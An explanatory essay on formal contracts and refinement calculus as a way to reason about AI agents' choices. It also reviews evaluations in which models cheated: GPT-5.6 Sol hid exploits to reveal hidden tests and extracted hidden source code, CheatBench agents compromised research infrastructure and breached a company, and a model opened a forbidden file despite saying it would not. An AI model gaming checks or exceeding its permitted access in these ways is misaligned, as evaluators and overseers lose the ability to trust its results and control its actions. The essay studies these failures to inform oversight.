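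The final score may be wrong as well. In the translation study, the language model wrote both the test inputs and the code that ran them, so a translation could get a perfect score without being tested on any hard cases. In the third study, the search used tests that the model had written, while Li and colleagues measured accuracy with separate tests that the agent never saw.

Like any program that backtracks, the search must also be able to return to an earlier state. EnCompass copies the program's variables, but the translation agent writes files too, so Li and colleagues used Git, which keeps different versions of files, to prevent one branch from overwriting another's files.

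Li and colleagues state that they make no theoretical claims. The user gets the best-scoring result the search found, with no guarantee that it meets the goal or that no better result exists.

### Language models inside a refinement calculus

A system can avoid relying on scores if it accepts only steps that it can prove correct. Cai, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Automated program refinement*, take this approach with a tool called Refine4LLM. They described an earlier version, LLM4PR, in *Towards Large Language Model Aided Program Refinement* (2024). The user supplies a specification made up of a condition that holds at the start and a goal for the end. The earlier version turns it into a program in small steps:

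1. The language model picks a refinement law, such as splitting the task in two, assigning a value or introducing a loop. It also fills in the details, such as the value to assign.
2. The tool works out the condition that has to hold for the law to apply.
3. Automatic provers try to prove that condition.
4. If they succeed, the tool applies the law and continues with whatever is left to implement. If they fail, the model receives the error, with a counterexample if there is one, and tries again. After repeated failures, the tool goes back a step and asks for a different law.

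Cai and colleagues illustrate this with a program for square roots. When they asked GPT-4 for one directly, its program searched for the root of N between 0 and N. That fails when N is below 1, because the root is then larger than N (the root of 0.25 is 0.5).

In the refinement version, the program has to find numbers x and y with x² ≤ N < y² and y ≤ x + e, where e is the margin of error. The model first splits off the task of finding any x and y with x² ≤ N < y². It proposes x := 0 and y := N + 1, so the provers have to show that 0 ≤ N < (N + 1)², which is true for every N ≥ 0. If it had proposed y := N, no prover could have accepted the step, because the condition N < N² is false for N = 0.25.

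The second task is to bring x and y closer together. The model generates a candidate loop that tests the midpoint between them and moves x or y there, whichever keeps x² ≤ N < y² true. With N = 2 and e = 0.1, the program starts with x = 0 and y = 3 and stops after five rounds with x = 1.40625 and y = 1.5.

Every accepted step is a refinement in the usual sense, because it removes demonic choices that the specification left open. The angelic choice is which law to apply at each stage of building the program, and one suitable law is enough. If the model chooses poorly, the tool may waste time or fail to find a program, but a sound prover will not accept an incorrect step.

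The guarantee still has gaps. It covers only what the specification states, and a person has to check that the specification expresses what the user wants. Cai and colleagues had GPT-4 write formal specifications for 157 programming tasks, checked them all by hand, and found that 115 were right. Their tool also accepts some loops without a proof that they end. Rounding errors can make such a loop run forever, so the tool can add an assertion that stops the program when an iteration makes no progress. In the language of contracts, the program then commits a breach in finite time instead of by running forever.

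Refine4LLM can also learn new refinement laws and add them to its collection. According to its installation guide, Refine4LLM uses Coq and four automatic provers, and its developers ran their experiments with GPT-4 Turbo. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026) uses a language model to guide stepwise refinement in hardware design.

### Who chooses and who checks

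The four approaches divide the angel's work differently:

| Approach | Who chooses | What checks the choice | What the result guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelic programming | a solver, then the programmer | assertions on test inputs | the program passes those tests |
| Angelic planning | the planner | bounds on reachable states | the plan reaches the goal, if the bounds are correct |
| EnCompass | a language model proposes and a search selects | a score | no better-scoring run turned up in the search |
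| Refine4LLM | a language model | automatic provers | the program meets its specification, provided that it ends |

A failed search also means something different in each case. In angelic programming, it can prove that a partly written program cannot be completed correctly. If a complete planner finds no plan, the hierarchy contains none. With a language model, failure may only mean that the model did not propose the right answer, so another attempt or a better model could still succeed.

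### How success falls as the demands rise

Cai and colleagues' 2024 experiments show how much an agent's measured success depends on the strictness of the check. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, and EvalPlus, which has the same tasks but on average more than 80 times as many tests. Seven tasks had no suitable formal specification, so the methods that needed one faced only 157:

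| Method | Passed HumanEval | Passed EvalPlus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a description in words | 145 of 164 | 128 of 164 |
| GPT-4 with a description and a formal specification | 148 of 157 | 142 of 157 |
| LLM4PR with a formal specification | 150 of 157 | 150 of 157 |

When GPT-4 was given only a description, its success rate fell from 88% to 78% under the stricter tests. Every LLM4PR program that passed the first set of tests also passed the stricter set. Even if the seven missing tasks count as failures, LLM4PR solved 91% of all the tasks. But part of its advantage came from the specification itself, since GPT-4 with a specification still passed 90% of its tasks under the stricter tests. GPT-4 was more than a year old at the time, so newer models may not show drops of the same size.

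Longer tasks cause a similar drop because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and every step matters, it completes 20 steps correctly only 36% of the time. Checking each step and repeating it after a failure can help a great deal, but how much depends on the checker. If the checker accepts every correct result and half of the wrong ones, then out of 100 attempts at a step it accepts on average 95 correct results and 2.5 wrong ones, so 97.4% of accepted results are correct. This raises the agent's chance of completing all 20 steps correctly to only 59%. With a checker that rejects every wrong result, the agent would always succeed in the end if it could repeat each step as often as needed.

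## What does a proof guarantee if an AI system makes the choices?

Suppose that someone has proved a contract S correct for a precondition p and a goal q, and that an AI system makes the angelic choices in S. The proof shows that a winning strategy exists from every state in p, but not that the system has found one. Starting from a state in p, the system is certain to reach q if three conditions hold:

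- S describes the real moves.
- The assumptions in S hold, and the other parties keep to the contract.
- The system follows a winning strategy.

If an assumption fails, the system still succeeds by the calculus's definition, but the final state may lie outside q. If S describes the moves incorrectly or the system plays badly, even that success is no longer certain. A policy derived from a proof, such as the Nim program, follows a winning strategy by construction, but a learned system gets its behaviour from training, so its users need other evidence that it follows one.

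### Evidence for each condition

The guarantee still holds if the contract lists a demonic move that never happens or leaves out an angelic move that the system never uses. It fails if the contract omits a move the environment can make, if the winning strategy relies on a move the system cannot make, or if the system makes a move that the contract does not list.

The best evidence about a computer system's moves comes from software that restricts which tools and files the system can use and logs what it does with them. Such restrictions can have gaps. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation with reduced safeguards in which agents compromised research infrastructure and then breached a separate company. A contract that listed only the permitted moves would not have covered either step.

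Software can check some assumptions while the system runs, for instance that an input is positive. Others concern machines and people. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) advise scepticism about components that interact physically with their surroundings or depend on a human operator. A good operating record is evidence for such an assumption but doesn't prove it.

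The condition about strategy is the hardest to support. If a system fails at random on 1% of tasks, it has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. Passing 300 in a row is therefore fair evidence of a failure rate below 1%, provided that later tasks resemble the tests and the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. It is poor evidence that the system will succeed against a demon, which may pick a situation in which the system fails. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

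A system's stated intentions are weak evidence too. In one CheatBench task, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its ability. After seven rejected designs, it wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submission, but opened the file in its next action.

It is safer to have software check every move. If a filter allows only moves that a proof like the one for Nim shows to be winning, the system can pick among them at random and still win. The evidence then has to be about the filter rather than the system. But the filter needs an invariant, and it is hard to imagine one for open-ended work such as writing a report.

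### Angelic for one goal, demonic for another

The word "angelic" describes how a choice relates to a goal, not a kind of agent. If an agent always picks the option with the highest score, its choice is angelic for the goal "high score". An analyst cannot count on that choice to serve the goal "honest work", so has to treat it as demonic for that goal.

An agent's behaviour in one task is also a poor guide to its behaviour in another. Phan and colleagues gave agents hard tasks and opportunities to cheat. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to cheat in 2% of board games and in 100% of its attempts at professional knowledge work.

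A small example shows what depends on the reading. A system can handle a task in three ways:

- **safe**: it finishes the task and causes no harm.
- **risky**: it finishes the task, and the demon decides whether harm results.
- **stop**: it leaves the task unfinished and causes no harm.

The goal is "finished and unharmed", and only the option *safe* guarantees it. If the system's choice is angelic, the proof succeeds because one such option is enough. If the choice is demonic, every option must guarantee the goal, so the proof fails because *risky* and *stop* do not.

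Suppose the system can only do *safe*, and its designer adds *risky* as an option. On the angelic reading this is a refinement, since *safe* ⊑ *safe* ⊔ *risky*, so the guarantee still holds. On the demonic reading the refinement runs the other way, *safe* ⊓ *risky* ⊑ *safe*, and the guarantee no longer holds. Giving an AI system a new tool is therefore certain to be an improvement only if the system will use it well.

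| Options | Goal | Angelic choice | Demonic choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | finished and unharmed | guaranteed | guaranteed |
| safe, risky, stop | finished and unharmed | guaranteed | not guaranteed |
| safe, stop | unharmed | guaranteed | guaranteed |
| safe, risky, stop | finished | guaranteed, but may cause harm | not guaranteed |
| safe, risky | finished | guaranteed, but may cause harm | guaranteed, but may cause harm |

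The angelic reading is useful for finding out whether a task is possible. If the proof fails even on that reading, no system, however capable, can guarantee the goal with these moves, and the designer has to change the moves or the goal. The demonic reading is too strict for this purpose because almost any system that can do a job can also leave it undone, so the proof would nearly always fail.

The demonic reading is better for deciding what to allow the system to do. Its proofs cover any system that keeps to the listed moves, including one that misunderstands its task, so they require no evidence about the system's strategy. The demonic reading also shows which options to remove. If risky is removed, even a demonic choice guarantees "unharmed", though the work may never get done.

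A designer can combine the two readings by letting a person make the final choice. The system only proposes safe, risky or stop. After seeing the proposal, the person either carries it out or does the task safely without the system. The system's choice is demonic and the person's is angelic, and "finished and unharmed" is guaranteed again. The guarantee holds only if the person can recognise a risky proposal and do the task alone. Bloem and colleagues describe a related scheme for autopilots and driver assistance, in which the controller calls on a human operator before it reaches a situation where it might fail.

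### Gaps in the stated goal

With the goal "finished", the proof in the example is valid but does not rule out harm. AI systems that write verified code have found similar gaps. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), a language model had to write a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates. The formal goal required the result to be sorted. It also required each number to be in the result exactly when it was in the input and occurred once in the result. The model's function always returned the empty list. No number is in that list and none occurs there once, so the second requirement holds for every number, and the proof checker accepted the program.

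Sometimes a verified program has almost no goal to satisfy. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a method in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On HumanEval, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. In the calculus, the goal of such a program is "any final state", which it reaches by finishing without a breach.

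Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a definition in a separate specification. Vempaty and colleagues note that the other 98.1% could still be meaningful, because a program can state a useful postcondition directly. They blame the habit of reporting one verification figure, not the method they reproduced. Their own system accepts only programs whose postconditions include such a reference, yet 11.5% of its verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests.

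If a model writes both the goal and the program, the same mistake can appear in both. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that three models wrote for incorrect code. Some of these specifications let the verifier accept the code. For every model, more than half of those faulty specifications repeated the code's mistake, and the rest were too weak to rule it out.

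Dividing the work between two models does not always help. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) had one model formalise a set of eligibility rules and another write a program from its own reading of them. In one case, the program called the first model's formula. The verifier confirmed that the program and the formula agreed, although the second model had contributed no reading of its own.

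### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had to decide what counts as success when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using a strategy that the task disallows.

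GPT-5.6 Sol did both. In one task it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
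|---|---|---|
| count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. In contract terms, this adds an assertion that the system stays within the rules, and a system that breaks them loses even if every hidden test passes. Counting cheating as success removes the assertion and leaves only the goal that the tests pass. The same behaviour then gives a time horizon more than 20 times as long.

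METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication, and METR states that this review did not change its conclusions.

Phan and colleagues later compared nine agents and found overall cheating rates from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Adding "Don't cheat!" or a similar reminder to the prompt often reduced cheating but did not reliably prevent it.

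Another set of tests, by the security company Gray Swan, gave lower rates, ranging from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1% in these tests and 11.2% in the other set, which shows how much the rate depends on the test. Even a true rate of 0.8% per task would mean a 55% chance of at least one violation in 100 independent tasks.

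### Winning through a failed assumption

A contract can state the right goal and still let the agent win without doing the work. Take

x := −1 ; [x ≥ 0]

For any goal q, the rules give:

1. The assumption [x ≥ 0] reaches q from states where x < 0 or q already holds.
2. Before the assignment, −1 replaces x, which gives "−1 < 0, or q holds with x = −1". Since −1 < 0 is true, every starting state qualifies.

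The contract x := −1 ; [x ≥ 0] sets x to −1 and then assumes that x is at least 0. Because that assumption is false, the contract equals magic and achieves every goal, including "finished and unharmed". If W is a contract for doing the real work, the choice W ⊔ (x := −1 ; [x ≥ 0]) also equals magic, so an agent can count as achieving its goal by making its own assumption false instead of doing the work.

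Treating the choice as demonic hides the problem. The statement W ⊓ (x := −1 ; [x ≥ 0]) equals W, because the calculus assumes that the demon never takes the second option, which would breach the contract. A real system might take that option and leave the work undone.

The test for such miracles uses ∅, the goal that no state satisfies. Back and colleagues call a contract S strict if S.∅ = ∅, which means that the angel cannot force its release from any starting state. The contract x := −1 ; [x ≥ 0] is not strict, because its S.∅ contains every state. Sequences and angelic choices of strict contracts are strict, and Back and colleagues show that a strict contract stays strict when the angel may repeat it any finite number of times. But a demonic choice is strict if even one of its options is, so the test would miss a miracle offered as the alternative to a strict W. The analyst should therefore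 test each option separately.

Strictness also rules out reasonable assumptions. The assumption [x ≥ 0] fails the test on its own, because x may be negative at the start. If the precondition p guarantees x ≥ 0, it is enough to check that no state in p belongs to S.∅. The contract x := −1 ; [x ≥ 0] fails this weaker test too, unless p is empty.

The Nim contract of Back and von Wright cannot pass either test and still let the angel win, because every win in it is a release. An analyst can avoid the miracle by letting the loop end when the angel wins:

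while x ≠ 0 do {Move} ; {x ≠ 0} ; [Move]

With the goal x = 0, this contract has the same winning region as before. It is strict because the demon always has a match to take on its turn.

### The same loophole in reactive synthesis

Reactive synthesis tools usually look for a system that satisfies "if the environment meets its assumptions, the system meets its guarantees". This statement is also true if the assumptions are false. Bloem and colleagues compare the problem to a coach who promises to win a match provided that no player gets injured, and who can then keep the promise by injuring a player.

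In one technical example, a system must grant every request one step later. The specification assumes that requests keep coming forever and that no request is repeated before it is granted. A system that never grants anything satisfies this specification, because after the first request the environment must either repeat it before a grant or stop making requests, and both violate the assumptions.

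Even if the system does not cause an assumption about its environment to fail, its specification does not require it to keep working afterwards. Bloem and colleagues describe a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes at a time. When too many arrive, it may serve none of them, although it could have handled most of them as usual.

One remedy is to rank the outcomes instead of dividing them into success and failure. Bloem and colleagues illustrate this with values whose order matters but whose size does not:

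| Outcome | Usual value | Cooperative value |
|---|---|---|
| assumptions and guarantees both hold | 1 | 1 |
| only the guarantees hold | 1 | 0.75 |
| only the assumptions hold | 0 | 0.25 |
| neither holds | 1 | 0 |

On the cooperative scale, a coach who injures a player and loses ranks below one who loses honestly. However, Bloem and colleagues argue that every method they survey falls short of at least one of their four aims. These are to be correct, to do well when assumptions fail, to keep trying when success is uncertain, and to help the environment meet the assumptions made about it.

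Another remedy is to check the assumptions. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) requires that some environment can satisfy them, so that the system cannot trivially make them false. In the calculus, this corresponds to checking that the starting states lie outside S.∅. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) proposes computing the positions from which the system can break the safety assumptions, so that a designer can inspect them.

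*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) shows that real tools exploit the loophole. In its example, a robot shares a maze of six cells with a moving obstacle. The robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners, on the assumption that the obstacle keeps visiting the other two. The designer wants them to take turns in the passage between the two sides.

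The synthesis tool slugs found a different strategy. If the obstacle moves to the upper part of the maze, the robot goes to the lower left corner and stays there forever. The obstacle can then no longer visit that corner, so the assumption fails and the robot "wins" without ever reaching the upper left.

Majumdar and colleagues therefore require that, at every point in the game, the environment can still meet its recurring obligations. This requirement concerns what remains possible, not just what happens in one play, so an ordinary goal cannot express it. Applied to contracts, a check at every point would also catch a miracle in one branch of a demonic choice. Their algorithm finds the turn-taking strategy, and its worst-case running time grows at the same rate as the usual method's. The robot still doesn't have to meet its own goal if the obstacle could keep visiting its corners but doesn't.

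### Where the analogy breaks down

A breach ends the game in the calculus, but a real system that breaks a rule carries on and may benefit if nobody notices. An assertion therefore constrains an AI system in practice only if someone can detect a breach. METR, for example, had to detect breaches before it could mark attempts as failures.

The demon is also an imperfect model of a system that misbehaves. A demon would try to prevent the goal whatever the task's wording, but real systems respond to wording. In one chess task, cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues replaced a request to beat the best chess algorithms with a request to show chess ability against other players. Calling a system's choice demonic limits what an analyst may rely on, but doesn't predict or explain what the system will do.

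METR and CheatBench judged behaviour with tests, reviewers or other models, and neither had proved that a winning strategy existed, so their results aren't failures of a proof either. The results show that a system can meet a checker's condition without serving its purpose, but not how often this would happen with a carefully written contract.
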